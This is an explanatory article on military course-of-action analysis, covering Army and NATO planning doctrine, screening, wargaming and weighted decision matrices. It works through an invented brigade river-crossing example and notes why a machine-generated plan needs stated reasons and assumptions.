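# Course-of-action analysis in military planning and the reasons a machine recommendation must give

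## How a military staff develops courses of action

Course-of-action analysis is the part of military planning in which a staff develops several ways to accomplish a mission, tests each against what the enemy might do, compares them, and recommends one to the commander. The US Army also uses the term more narrowly, for the testing step alone. The method is older than computers, but it now matters to people who build planning software, because a commander needs grounds for accepting a plan whether it comes from a staff or a machine.

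### Commanders, staffs and doctrine

A commander is responsible for the mission and makes the decision. The staff, a group of officers and senior enlisted soldiers, prepares for that decision by collecting information, calculating times and supplies, devising plans and writing the orders. The work is specialized. According to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a lessons-learned paper on large-scale combat operations (LSCO), the cell that plans furthest ahead in an Army division has nine authorized posts. These include planners for maneuver, intelligence, fires and supply, and an operations research analyst, who does mathematical modeling.

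Armed forces set out this process in doctrine. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) distinguishes policy, which prescribes, from doctrine, which describes and supplies common terms. The manual, AJP-5 Edition B, took effect on 17 June 2026 and replaced Edition A. NATO wrote it mainly for planning whole campaigns but considers it useful for smaller operations too. Its planning activities run from initiation and mission analysis, through the development, analysis and comparison of courses of action, to the commander's decision and the writing of the plan. The new edition also includes the steps of risk management in each stage.

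The US Army's counterpart is Field Manual (FM) 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*. It contains the military decision-making process (MDMP), the seven-step method a commander and staff use to turn a mission into an order. The current edition appears to be from November 2024, which the Army's January 2026 paper lists alongside its May 2022 predecessor. Older writing often cites FM 6-0 instead. Stenson (2022) reported in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* that the Army withdrew an earlier FM 5-0 in 2012 and brought the number back in 2022, when it moved the planning material over from FM 6-0.

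For operations that involve more than one service, American planners use Joint Publication 5-0. The U.S. Army War College's *Campaign Planning Handbook* (2020) sets out the publication's joint planning process in seven steps, which match the Army's almost one for one. The Marines use the Marine Corps Planning Process, in which the wargame is the third step, as described in the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*. It is the fourth step in the Army's process because the Army, unlike the Marines, counts the receipt of the mission as a separate step. The differences are small enough that the Army's version can represent all three.

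### An invented example: the river crossing

In a hypothetical example, a brigade receives an order at noon to seize a river crossing by dawn, at six the next morning, so that the division behind it can cross. The brigade has three combat battalions, supported by artillery and engineers. It can reach two crossing sites, a bridge in the north with a good road leading to it and a ford in the south. The enemy has one company at each site and an armored battalion in reserve, which can concentrate in the north or the south before dawn, but not both. The brigade's intelligence officer thinks the reserve is more likely to go north because of the road.

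The staff comes up with three plans. In Plan A, the whole brigade attacks along the northern road to the bridge. In Plan B, the whole brigade crosses the southern ford. In Plan C, one battalion attacks at each site and the third waits to follow whichever attack goes better.

### The seven steps

The step names below come from the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020). Each step builds on the one before it, so an early error carries through to later steps.

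| Step | Main input | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | An order from the higher headquarters, or the expectation of one | A planning timeline, the commander's initial guidance, a first warning order |
| 2. Mission analysis | The higher order, maps, intelligence, the state of the unit | A problem statement and mission statement, the commander's intent, facts and assumptions, evaluation criteria |
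| 3. Course of action development | The mission statement, the commander's guidance, likely enemy plans | Several courses of action, each with a statement and a sketch |
| 4. Course of action analysis | Those courses of action and the enemy's | Corrected courses of action, with their weak points on record |
| 5. Course of action comparison | Wargame results and evaluation criteria | A staff recommendation |
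| 6. Course of action approval | The recommendation | The commander's choice, often with changes |
| 7. Orders production, dissemination and transition | The approved course of action | An order in the hands of the people who will carry it out |

Receipt of mission is mostly about time. The executive officer draws up a timeline for the staff, and the commander decides whether to shorten the process. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook compiled from older doctrine, the first warning order must give at least the type of operation, its general location, the initial timeline and any movement or reconnaissance that must start at once. As a rule of thumb, a headquarters may use one third of the available time and leaves the rest for the units below it to do their own planning. The brigade at the river has eighteen hours, so its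 staff should finish by six in the evening.

In mission analysis, the staff works out what the problem is. The Center for Army Lessons Learned divides this work into eighteen sub-steps. The staff reads the higher order closely and studies the ground, the weather and the enemy. It also separates the tasks that the order states from those it only implies. At the river, for example, the order to seize a crossing implies clearing any mines on the far bank and keeping the crossing fit for a division's traffic. Meanwhile, the commander analyzes the mission separately. According to the handbook, this lets the commander judge the staff's work quickly. For example, a commander who has already considered the ford will notice if the staff has overlooked it.

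The seventeenth sub-step is to set the evaluation criteria, such as speed or expected losses, that the staff will later use to compare the plans. This happens before any plan exists. According to a course at Marine Corps University, Marine commanders name theirs after the plans exist but before the wargame, and examples include tempo, risk, supply and potential casualties. Both approaches set the criteria before the results are known, which makes it harder to choose criteria that favor a preferred plan.

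The 2020 guide lists the steps of course of action development in order. The staff first assesses the situation, including relative combat power, and then generates options. Next, it arrays forces, which means estimating how many units each task needs. It then refines the result into a concept, assigns a headquarters to each group of units, and finally prepares the sketch and the statement.

In the step 4 wargame, the staff plays each plan against enemy responses, turn by turn. It then compares the remaining plans, often with a decision matrix, and briefs the commander on its recommendation. After the commander decides, the staff writes the order and hands it over. Trainers quoted in the Army's 2026 paper found that one planning cell typically passes a plan to the next by dropping files into a shared folder. They recommend a face-to-face briefing over a map, partly because a fresh team asks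 questions and finds problems that the original planners have stopped seeing.

The Army's own trainers have been unhappy for at least a decade with how units follow the seven steps. In 2015 the Center for Army Lessons Learned described a significant loss of the ability to plan in detail, and noted that units short of time often left steps out. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduced a new handbook meant to reverse bad trends in exercises, and reminded staffs that the process is more than a formality. The U.S. Army paper of 2026 reports that in most of the large exercises Army trainers watched, divisions skipped course of action analysis and published plans that were still only concepts. The paper gives no counts, and the people reporting the problem also teach the method, so the size of the problem is hard to judge. The omission still matters, because step 4 is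 where staffs first test a plan against an opponent.

### Courses of action, statements and sketches

A course of action (COA) is a broad plan for accomplishing a mission, one of several candidates that the staff presents to a commander. The Sri Lanka Navy's planning doctrine defines it as "a broadly stated potential solution". A COA specifies who attacks where, in what order and for what purpose. The staff adds the hour-by-hour detail after the wargame.

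Planners express a COA as a statement and a sketch. The statement briefly says who does what, when, where, how and why, and it names the main effort, the reserve and the risk the commander would accept. For plan B it might run: "The brigade crosses at the southern ford at 0300, Second Battalion leading, and seizes the high ground on the far bank in order to open a crossing for the division by dawn. First Battalion follows. Third Battalion is the reserve. The brigade accepts risk in the north, where only a reconnaissance troop watches the road." The sketch shows the same plan on a map, with symbols for the units, arrows for their movement and lines for the boundaries between them. Each form helps planners find faults in the other. Readers may not notice that a statement puts two battalions on one narrow track, but overlapping arrows on the sketch are hard to miss. The statement also gives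 the purpose of the attack, which the sketch has no room for.

### Screening

Marine Corps University teaches that a course of action (COA) must pass two sets of tests before it becomes the plan. The first set, the screening criteria, is pass-or-fail and the same for every mission: the COA must be suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete. The commander chooses the second set, the evaluation criteria.

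A suitable plan accomplishes the mission in the way the commander intends. Suppose a planner proposes using artillery to destroy the bridge and the enemy company around it. The attack might defeat the company, but the plan is unsuitable because the division needs the bridge.

A course of action is feasible if the unit can carry it out with the time, space and resources available. A plan to use a third crossing site far upstream is not feasible if the brigade cannot get there before noon, even if the site is free of enemy troops. Nor is a plan that needs two sets of bridging equipment when the brigade has only one.

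A plan is acceptable if the expected gain justifies the losses. The brigade could rush the bridge in daylight this afternoon without waiting for its artillery, and the attack might well succeed. But if it left too few soldiers to hold the far bank against a counterattack, the losses would be out of proportion to the gain. This test depends on judgment more than the other four, because someone has to decide how much loss the crossing is worth. The order from above may hint at the answer but rarely gives a number.

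The fourth criterion, distinguishability, requires each plan to differ meaningfully from the others. A plan D that uses the same northern road, battalions and bridge as plan A but starts half an hour later fails this test, even if it is a good plan, because the commander has no meaningful choice between A and D. Staffs sometimes produce such near-copies, or plainly weak alternatives, just to reach the required number of plans. Planners call the weak ones throwaway courses of action.

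A complete plan covers the mission from start to finish. A version of plan B that ends once the battalions are over the ford would be incomplete because it leaves out who clears the mines, who holds the high ground when the enemy reserve arrives, and how fuel and ammunition follow. One sentence on each of those points would be enough at this stage.

Plans A, B and C pass all five tests, on what the staff believes at six in the evening.

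### Why doctrine asks for several plans

A staff develops more than one course of action partly because the process requires a comparison. The Center for Army Lessons Learned describes the military decision-making process (MDMP) as a way to develop and compare courses of action and decide on the best, which takes at least two. A stronger reason is that the best plan may depend on what the enemy chooses to do. NATO calls planning a process for confronting changing conditions and "a wilful adversary".

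Simple arithmetic shows this in the river example. When staffs array forces, they use minimum ratios drawn from past battles. The best known is three attackers to one defender in a prepared position. Here a company counts as a third of a battalion. If the enemy reserve goes south, plan A puts three battalions against one company at the bridge, a ratio of nine to one. If the reserve goes north, the same three battalions face one and a third, and the ratio drops to 2.25 to one, below the minimum. Plan B gives the same ratios with north and south reversed. Under plan C, one battalion faces a lone company at whichever site the reserve does not go to, a ratio of three to one that doubles once the third battalion joins. But at the site where the reserve has gone, the attacking battalion is outnumbered and may suffer badly.

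Such ratios ignore surprise, terrain and the quality of the troops, so on their own they are a weak basis for choosing a plan. But they show that none of the three plans is best against both enemy choices. A commander who saw only plan B, with its nine-to-one ratio, would not learn that the ratio depends on a guess about where the enemy will be.

Rejected plans also keep some of their value. The Army's 2026 paper repeats a doctrinal standard that a good plan helps people act effectively when events do not go as expected. If the ford floods at midnight, a staff that has already worked through plan A can use it as a branch, a variation prepared for a stated condition.

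According to the same paper, a division in combat cannot realistically complete the whole process every day, especially for multiple courses of action. To save hours, commanders may therefore tell the staff to develop fewer plans, or only one, which leaves no other plan to compare it with.

### Facts and assumptions

In planning, a fact is something the staff has good grounds to treat as established. An assumption is something the staff does not know but takes as true so that planning can continue. The two are easy to confuse. A drone filmed the bridge at eleven this morning, so it is a fact that the bridge was standing then. It is an assumption that the bridge will still be standing when the first vehicles reach it before dawn, since the enemy may have wired it for demolition. In the south, a patrol measured the ford last night and found it shallow enough for every vehicle in the brigade.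 Plan B depends on the assumption that rain in the hills will not raise the water before morning.

Planners check whether an assumption is likely to be true and whether planning needs it. A staff that assumed "The enemy will abandon both sites overnight" would fail the first test, because it would be assuming away the problem it has to solve. An assumption about the weather next week fails the second, because nothing in a dawn crossing depends on it. Planners also receive some assumptions from higher authorities. The U.S. Army War College handbook notes that national strategic direction ideally includes planning assumptions.

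The staff then checks any assumption that survives both questions. Mission analysis has eighteen sub-steps. The staff identifies facts and assumptions in the sixth, lists the information the commander most needs in the eighth, and plans how to collect it in the ninth. Checking continues after the order is issued. In the U.S. Army, the cell that prepares the next fight uses reports and reconnaissance to turn assumptions "into facts or non-facts." For the brigade, this could mean sending a patrol back to the ford at midnight with a measuring pole. If the water has risen too far, plan B is no longer feasible even if it passed the screening, because that result depended on the assumptions behind it.

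### Justification, explanation and the bare optimal plan

If the staff recommends plan B, the commander might ask how the staff arrived at it or why it is the right plan. These are different questions, and people often answer one when asked the other.

An explanation is an account of how a person or system arrived at a recommendation. For example, a staff may have recommended plan B because the operations officer crossed a ford on an exercise last year and thought of it first this time too, and the others filled in the details. That explanation may be true and complete, but it doesn't give the commander a reason to send a brigade across the ford. A justification gives the reasons for choosing a recommendation, however anyone arrived at it. The justification for plan B would be that the enemy reserve will probably go north, that it would then need longer to come back south than the brigade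 needs to cross, and that the ford is passable if the rain holds off. The commander can check each of those claims without knowing who suggested the ford.

A machine can also explain where its recommendation came from without justifying it. A program might report that it simulated ten thousand battles and that plan B had the highest average score. Even if the report is accurate, it helps justify plan B only if the commander also knows what the simulated enemy could do and which outcomes raised the score.

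A bare optimal plan gives the commander even less information. It maximizes some score in some model but comes without alternatives, assumptions or reasons. In the river example, it would be a timetable for crossing the ford at three in the morning, labeled as the best solution. The timetable may be excellent, but the commander cannot tell from it that plans A and C existed, that its success depends on the depth of the water, or whether the score included the soldiers the brigade would lose.

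## Wargaming a plan against the enemy's responses

Screening removes plans that could never work, but it takes little account of the enemy. The staff uses a wargame to see how a plan fares against opposition. Officers gather around a map and move their own units and the enemy's in turn, following one COA until it runs into trouble, then fix it and continue. They compare the plans only after wargaming them.

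The U.S. Army staff guide *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020) lists wargaming as one of three ways to analyze a COA. In the second, a few key leaders talk the plan through over a map, which is quick but leaves most of the detail unsettled. In the third, the staff runs a computer simulation, which produces numbers, but few headquarters have the software or anyone who can use it well.

### Setting up the game

The Center for Army Lessons Learned divides wargaming into eight steps, the first six of which are preparation. The staff gathers the map, unit symbols, finished COAs, and each section's current figures for fuel, ammunition and so on. It lists the friendly forces and keeps that list the same for every COA, because otherwise one plan might look better only because it had an extra artillery battery. It then reviews its assumptions, lists the critical events and any decision points it already knows of,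 and chooses a wargaming method and a way to record the results. The seventh step is to play and assess the wargame, and the eighth is an optional briefing.

A critical event is one that directly affects whether the mission succeeds. It may be an essential task, a complicated movement that needs close study, or something that forces a major decision, such as the enemy committing its reserve. Plan A has at least three: the move up a single road in the dark, the assault on the bridge, and the arrival of the enemy's armored battalion.

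The method determines how much of the map the staff looks at. In the belt method, the staff divides the area into strips running from side to side and plays them in order. The U.S. Army notes that commanders prefer this method because it lets the staff simultaneously consider every force that affects an event. In the avenue-in-depth method, the staff follows one route from start to finish, beginning with the main attack. This suits ground where hills or water keep the routes apart. In the box method, the staff plays only what happens in one critical place, such as a landing zone or a river crossing. This is the fastest method, but the staff has to assume that units elsewhere can cope and that the attackers reach the edge of the box in good order.

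NATO divides wargames by phase, by area, or by the conditions the plan must bring about. Playing toward those conditions saves time, but planners may then neglect the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. Ideally, a staff plays each of its own plans against both. For plan A, the two are the same, because the enemy reserve is more likely to go north and would also do the most harm there. For plan B, they differ, because the reserve would probably go north but would endanger the brigade by going south.

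Testing three plans against two enemy plans takes six games. For a moderately trained staff, the U.S. Army's planning factor is 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, the same again for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. Six games of one turn each would take six to nine hours, but the brigade has only six hours for the entire planning process, so the executive officer has to limit what the staff wargames. For plan A, the executive officer limits the game to a box around the bridge and the last stretch of road.

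### Who plays and who judges

The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and should try to win. The operations officer plays the brigade, and specialists in artillery, engineering, supply and other fields represent their areas. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* has separate red and green cells present their own plans and adds a civilian reaction to each turn.

In each turn, the side with the initiative acts, the other side reacts, and the first side answers with a counteraction. In the U.S. Army, the officer leading the game (the chief of staff, the executive officer or the lead planner) then rules on what happened. The Army recommends a separate facilitator to keep the game moving, so that the leader can concentrate on the problem. In NATO, a referee rules after hearing from liaison officers and specialists. The choice of judge matters because a lead planner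 may have written the plan being tested.

### One turn of plan A

The turn also uses the following invented details. The northern road runs ten kilometers from the brigade's assembly area to the bridge. Its last kilometer lies on an embankment across wet ground, where vehicles cannot leave the road, and a low hill overlooks it. At a crossroads four kilometers from the start, a track branches off and runs six kilometers to the southern ford. Vehicles driving without lights travel at ten kilometers an hour. The enemy's reserve is ninety minutes from either crossing.

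The Army's rule of thumb is that one turn of a brigade wargame covers six to eight hours. Here the leader sets the turn at six hours, from midnight to 0600, so that it covers both the approach and the fight. When the turn starts, it is dark, the bridge is standing, and all three battalions are in the assembly area.

In the action step, the operations officer presents each unit's task and purpose, what it will do, the orders it will give and the reports it will send. For example, First Battalion's task is to seize the bridge, and its purpose is to open the crossing for the division. It leaves at 0300 and reaches the bridge an hour later. Second Battalion follows at 0330 and Third at 0400.

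The movement officer already sees that the brigade will not fit on its road. Each of its three battalions has about a hundred vehicles, which stretch for five kilometers when spaced fifty meters apart, so the brigade needs fifteen kilometers of road and has ten. The staff had given plan A a force ratio of nine to one if the reserve went south, but that assumed all three battalions would be at the bridge. Only one can get there at first, so the attack begins at three to one even against a lone company.

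*Reaction.* The intelligence officer has put an observer on the hill. At about 0400, enemy guns shell First Battalion's leading company on the embankment. Wrecked vehicles block the road, and Second Battalion drives up behind and adds to the jam. The enemy commander, now sure where the attack is coming, sends the reserve north, where it will arrive at 0530.

*Counteraction.* Under the U.S. Army's rules, an attacking brigade can now change its own earlier moves in the turn. The staff now sends a company of Second Battalion out on foot at midnight to take the hill. The company walks about nine kilometers in the dark and starts its assault at 0330. From 0355 the artillery lays smoke in front of the bridge and fires on the enemy guns. Engineers travel behind the leading company with a vehicle that can push wrecks off the road. The rest of Second Battalion and all of Third wait at the crossroads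 until the embankment is clear.

The executive officer then rules that the enemy guns, though firing blind, hit the column. First Battalion loses a fifth of its vehicles and takes the bridge at 0500, half an hour before the reserve arrives.

### What the turn adds to the plan

Before this turn, plan A was little more than a route along a road. It now includes a task that nobody had thought of, taking the hill, and a required order of events. The hill has to be taken by 0355, with smoke at the same moment, and vehicles can move onto the embankment only after that.

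The turn also produced a decision point, a time or place at which the commander must choose between prepared options. The staff found it by asking what the brigade would do if the smoke failed and the road stayed blocked. Two battalions would be waiting at the crossroads and could still reach the ford. They would need perhaps ten minutes to receive the order, 36 minutes to drive the six kilometers, and about an hour to force a crossing. To meet the 0600 deadline, the commander has to decide by about 0415.

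Staffs write such a choice in the form "if, and, then", combining what the enemy is doing with the state of their own troops. In the U.S. Army's sample, the commander commits the reserve if the enemy has broken through a certain line and the battalion there is down to 60 percent of its strength. The entry for the river would read "*If* the enemy reserve has started north *and* wrecks still block the embankment at 0415, *then* Second and Third Battalions take the track to the ford." A decision point also creates a task for the intelligence section, which here must have someone watching the enemy reserve at four in the morning so that the commander knows whether it has moved.

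The move to the ford is a branch, and it looks attractive on paper. Two battalions would face one company. When the battalions attacked at 0500, the enemy reserve would have been driving north for an hour. It would need an hour to return and another ninety minutes to reach the ford, so it would arrive at 0730.

The branch also carries a risk, because First Battalion would stay at the bridge alone and from 0530 could face a company and an armored battalion together. The commander would be accepting heavy losses there in exchange for the southern crossing. Plan A now relies on the ford if things go badly, so the patrol that measures the water at midnight matters to both plans.

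### Recording the result

Staffs usually record the wargame in a synchronization matrix, a table with time along one side and military functions along the other. This extract shows plan A after the counteraction.

| | 0330–0400 | 0400–0415 | 0415–0500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Loses the hill by 0355 | Shells the embankment blind; reserve starts north | Reserve moving, due at the bridge at 0530 |
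| Maneuver | One company takes the hill; First Battalion moves up the road | First Battalion enters the embankment; the others wait at the crossroads | First Battalion takes the bridge |
| Fires | Smoke from 0355 | Smoke continues; fire on the enemy guns | Fire moves to the far bank |
| Engineers | Follow the leading company | Clear wrecks | Search the bridge for explosives |
| Intelligence | Scouts watch the reserve | Report its direction by 0410 | Track the reserve |
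| Decision point | | 0415: continue, or take the branch to the ford | |
| Risk | | | If the branch is taken, First Battalion is alone at the bridge |

Each officer can read down a column to see what the others need at that moment. For example, the smoke is useful only if the hill has been captured, and the decision at 0415 is possible only if the scouts have reported by 0410.

A full matrix is much larger. The U.S. Army's brigade example has separate columns for the action, reaction and counteraction of every turn, with rows for weather, the division's artillery, neighboring units, civilians and each of the brigade's own units. The Army advises staffs against filling in most of it beforehand, because one change to the plan can leave outdated entries in a dozen other cells. A quicker alternative is the sketch note, a numbered list of events that the staff matches to numbers on the map.

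Under NATO's stricter rule, planners may enter a wargame finding in the matrix only if a later evaluation confirms it as fact. They would therefore leave the smoke out of plan A's matrix until the artillery officer had checked that the guns were in range and had enough smoke shells.

### How staffs estimate losses

To rule that First Battalion would lose a fifth of its vehicles, the executive officer needs a way to estimate losses. The most common aid in the U.S. Army is a "correlation of forces and means" calculator. The user enters each side's combat power, and the program returns an estimate of relative strength and casualties. The officer then adjusts the result for morale, weather and anything else the program leaves out. The officer relies on experience and judgment alone when there is no calculator, and always does so when estimating effects on civilians.

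The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, bluntly criticizes this procedure in *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* The institute says Army doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power, even though these estimates strongly affect who wins a wargame. The three-to-one rule has no clear historical source or empirical backing, and it is unclear whether the ratio refers to soldiers, firepower or something broader. The calculator the Army's staff college introduced in 2012 still uses the rule. It also predicts losses from force ratios, although the institute maintains that historical research has found no correlation between the two.

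The institute has its own approach to combat modeling to defend, and it was criticizing a manual from 2014. But the 2020 guide still includes a table of "historical minimum planning ratios", with 3 to 1 for a deliberate attack and 2.5 to 1 for a hasty one. The Army tells planners that such comparisons are "subjective at best". It also explains the three-to-one figure by saying that a defender facing three times its own strength has a better than 51 percent chance of winning, which would give a brigade attacking at that ratio roughly even odds.

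Planners should therefore not rely heavily on either ratio at the river. The drop to 2.25 to one if the reserve goes north does not rule out plan A, and three to one at the bridge does not guarantee success. The estimate of a "fifth of its vehicles" is even less reliable, because it is based on a ratio whose link to losses is disputed, adjusted by one officer's sense of how well smoke works at night.

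### What a wargame result is evidence for

NATO's planning doctrine states that wargame results "do not validate or invalidate a COA". Planners should treat them as data points that bring out risks and opportunities. A test validates a plan only if a bad plan would probably fail it. In a staff wargame, the staff picks the enemy's moves, rules on the outcome, and fixes the plan partway through the turn, so a bad plan could easily survive, and a good one could lose because of a harsh ruling.

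The U.S. Army's rules are compatible with this in practice, though they appear to conflict with it. They require players to keep applying the screening criteria during the game and to reject any COA that fails one, but only after a serious attempt to fix it. Suppose plan A had required all three battalions to be over the bridge by 0430. A brigade with fifteen kilometers of vehicles needs ninety minutes to pass any point, so the last vehicle could not cross before 0530 even without enemy fire. The staff would be right to reject the plan because of this calculation, which the game brought to light but anyone could repeat without it.

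The findings from plan A's turn differ greatly in how easily they can be checked. The length of the column and the 0415 deadline depend on distances and speeds that an officer can check. If the track to the ford is muddy and vehicles manage only five kilometers an hour, the deadline moves to about 0340, and anyone can see why. The capture of the bridge at 0500 depends on a ruling, and a different executive officer might have said 0530 or never. The U.S. Army Command and General Staff College's *Command and Staff Decision Processes* (1996), a text for student officers, similarly distinguished movement rates, fuel consumption and weapons effects, which can be put into numbers, from leadership and the enemy's intentions, which cannot.

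A failure in a wargame is also more informative than a success. One believable enemy move, shelling the embankment, was enough to expose a flaw in plan A. A smooth turn might only have meant that the intelligence officer had missed the hill.

A commander also can't infer a plan's probability of success from a win in a wargame. Plan A took the bridge in one game, against moves that one person chose. Playing it ten more times with the same people would reveal more about those people than about the enemy. The win is therefore a poor reason to choose plan A. A good reason would be "An observer on that hill can stop the column, and we have a company to take the hill first," because the commander can examine both claims.

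### Where the step breaks down

The most common complaint about wargaming is lack of time. Guyer, Rovzar and Sprang (2021), in *Wargaming*, write that staffs often misunderstand the wargame or run it badly because they are rushed. Schuler, in *War-Gaming*, an article for an Army professional bulletin, calls COA analysis the least understood step of the planning process and says units seldom practice it. Both accounts rest on serving officers' impressions rather than measurements, but they agree with Army trainers' reports from large exercises. When time runs short, the Center for Army Lessons Learned wants the executive officer to make sure the staff wargames at least the main attack. Branches are then likely to be neglected, although the U.S. Army suggests giving them and other follow-on plans two thirds of the available time. CADET, a planning program covered in a later section, automated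 the wargaming step.

A passive enemy player does more damage, and the damage is harder to notice. If the intelligence officer had left the enemy company in its trenches, plan A would have come through the turn unchanged, and the record would have looked just as thorough. The intelligence officer has ordinary reasons to go easy, such as belonging to the same staff, working for the same commander and being tired. The U.S. Army's rules include not getting frustrated when this officer plays the enemy well, which suggests that players do. A speaker quoted by CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security, said that arguably the greatest gap in leaders' training was practice in making decisions "against a thinking enemy". A red team, a group trained to challenge the staff's thinking, can help if the headquarters has one.

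Staffs may also test a favored plan too leniently. The U.S. Army wants the officers who developed the COAs to take part in the wargame because they know the details, but warns them not to defend a COA just because it is their own or let a sense of "what the commander wants" affect the analysis. The order of moves adds to the problem because an attacking brigade sees the enemy's reaction and revises its own move just before the ruling, and the enemy can't respond until the next turn.

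Plan A benefited from this. Its counteraction was to attack the hill at 0330, half an hour before the column reached the embankment. But the attack would also warn the enemy, and an alert commander would send the reserve north at 0330 instead of 0400. The reserve would then reach the bridge at 0500, at the same time as First Battalion, and the half-hour margin that made the ruling look comfortable would be gone. A second turn that opened with the enemy's response would have shown the problem, but a staff that liked plan A and was short of time would be tempted to stop after the first.

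The last failure comes after the game, when people read one line of play as a forecast. A synchronization matrix looks like a timetable because it lists clock times. By midnight, officers who were not in the room may believe that First Battalion will take the bridge before 0500, when that is only what one officer ruled after one set of enemy moves. The intelligence officer, playing the enemy, chose to shell the embankment. The enemy could instead have blown up the bridge, and the matrix does not show that the staff never played that move. A staff can guard against this by listing, next to each result, the enemy moves it left out. For plan A, the demolition of the bridge should come first.

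## Comparing plans with evaluation criteria and a decision matrix

After the wargame, the brigade's staff has a corrected version of each plan and a record of its weak points. To decide which plan to recommend, the staff applies the evaluation criteria, often in a decision matrix, a table in which it ranks or scores each plan on each criterion and adds up the results. The totals depend on how the staff chose and weighted the criteria and, less obviously, on which plans it put in the table.

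### Choosing and defining the criteria

Criteria come mainly from the commander's judgment. The commander in Marine Corps University's example draws on experience and the mission, enemy, terrain, troops and time available. NATO wants the criteria to reflect what the commander considers most important, given the orders from higher command. The brigade's order sets a deadline of dawn, so speed is an obvious criterion. The staff adds surprise, losses, simplicity and sustainment (keeping the force supplied).

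There is no standard list of evaluation criteria. In *Tactical Decision Making*, his 1993 master's thesis at the Army's staff college, Davis reviewed American and foreign doctrine and found no agreement on how to select or use criteria. He proposed a model for infantry battalions and tried it on one scenario with two plans. He concluded that the model was suitable for teaching but needed field tests before units adopted it.

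A word such as "speed" can mean different things to different officers. The U.S. Army's older FM 6-0, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), therefore lists five elements of a well-defined criterion in its chapter on problem solving: a short title, a definition, a unit of measure, a benchmark and a formula. The formula states which values are better, for example that less is better or that moving at night is better than moving by day. At the river, "speed" is the clock time at which the division can start crossing. The benchmark is 0530, which leaves half an hour to spare, and the formula is that earlier is better.

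The benchmark lets the staff judge each plan on its own, whereas a comparison shows only which plan is better, even if both are bad. Staffs can base a benchmark on experience, a past success or an existing condition they consider desirable. They can also use the average of the plans under review, but the U.S. Army prefers this option least because it largely repeats the comparison.

The table below gives invented figures for the three plans. They come from the wargame of plan A and shorter games of plans B and C, and in all three the enemy reserve goes north. Plan B gives the enemy the most warning because engineers need an hour to lay matting on the banks of the ford, within earshot of the enemy company. Plan A needs more supplies than plan B because it uses smoke and artillery fire.

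| Criterion | Measure (lower or earlier is better) | Benchmark | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time the division can start crossing | 0530 | 0510 | 0550 | 0525 |
| Surprise | Minutes of warning the enemy gets | 45 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Losses | Vehicles lost | 25 | 20 | 12 | 34 |
| Simplicity | Moments when two units must act together | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Sustainment | Truckloads of supplies needed by noon | 35 | 30 | 24 | 40 |

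Plan A meets every benchmark. Plan B misses on speed and surprise, and plan C misses on the other three.

Criteria should also measure different things. If the staff added "time on the road" to this list, it would count speed twice without saying so. A sample matrix in Serbian doctrine lists both maneuver and mobility, and the same plan comes first on both.

### Settling the criteria before the results

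In the process Davis described in 1993, the staff chose its criteria after the wargame, during the comparison. He also wrote that the staff uses the criteria and the matrix to justify its recommendation to the commander. An officer who had come to like plan B during the wargame could therefore propose losses and simplicity as criteria and leave out surprise.

Later doctrine moved the choice of evaluation criteria to an earlier stage, which for the Army is mission analysis. A NATO commander includes the criteria in the guidance that starts course-of-action development. NATO also wants staffs to apply the same criteria and weights to every plan.

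These rules still leave some room for bias, because someone may already favor a plan when the criteria become final. The U.S. Army lets staffs refine the criteria while they develop the plans. A NATO commander may change the criteria after seeing the first drafts, though the planning group must then review them and, if necessary, discuss them with the commander.

### Giving the criteria weights

Criteria are rarely equally important, so staffs often give each one a weight. In the U.S. Army, the chief of staff or executive officer proposes the weights, and the commander adjusts or approves them. In one technique, the commander judges whether two criteria are equal or one is slightly, moderately or strongly favored, and the staff turns those answers into numbers from 1 to 4.

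Radovanović, Živković and Crnogorac (2025), in *Application of Decision-Making Support Model in the Operations Planning Process*, recommend a more systematic method for setting the weights, called DIBR II. The staff ranks the criteria by importance, then estimates how many times as important each one is as the one below it. Suppose losses are 1.5 times as important as speed, and speed is twice as important as surprise. The weights are then in the ratio 3:2:1, or 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 if they must add up to one.

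These answers imply that losses are three times as important as surprise. To check for consistency, the staff also asks the commander to compare the two directly and accepts a mismatch of up to 10 percent. An answer of 3.2 would pass, but an answer of 4 would fail because the weight it implies for surprise is too far from the one already calculated. The check can catch conflicting answers, but it can't show that consistent answers are right.

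### Recording how well each plan does

NATO lets the commander choose how the staff records the comparison, and gives five examples. Here they are applied to the speed of the three plans.

| Method | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Opens the crossing 50 minutes before dawn | Opens it 10 minutes before dawn, with little margin for delay | Opens it 35 minutes before dawn |
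| One-word descriptor | Good | Bad | Medium |
| Numerical rating, out of ten | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Rank order | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Plus, zero or minus | + | − | 0 |

A narrative comparison keeps the most information but is hard to combine across five criteria. Numerical ratings can show that plan C is closer to plan A than to plan B, but the staff has to agree on what a 7 means. Ranking the plans avoids that argument because the staff only has to agree on their order.

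### The arithmetic of the matrix

American staffs commonly use ranks. The best plan on a criterion gets a 1, the next a 2, and so on. The staff multiplies each rank by the weight of its criterion and adds up the results for each plan:

Total = (weight 1 × rank 1) + (weight 2 × rank 2) + … + (weight *n* × rank *n*)

The plan with the lowest total wins. Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison* teaches an unweighted version that adds the ranks. According to Radovanović and colleagues, the 2022 edition of FM 5-0 kept the weighted method, and many other armed forces use it, especially in NATO.

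With equal weights, the river matrix looks like this.

| | Speed | Surprise | Losses | Simplicity | Sustainment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **8** |
| Plan B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **9** |
| Plan C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **13** |

Plan A wins by one point, and plan C is far behind.

### How a losing plan can change the winner

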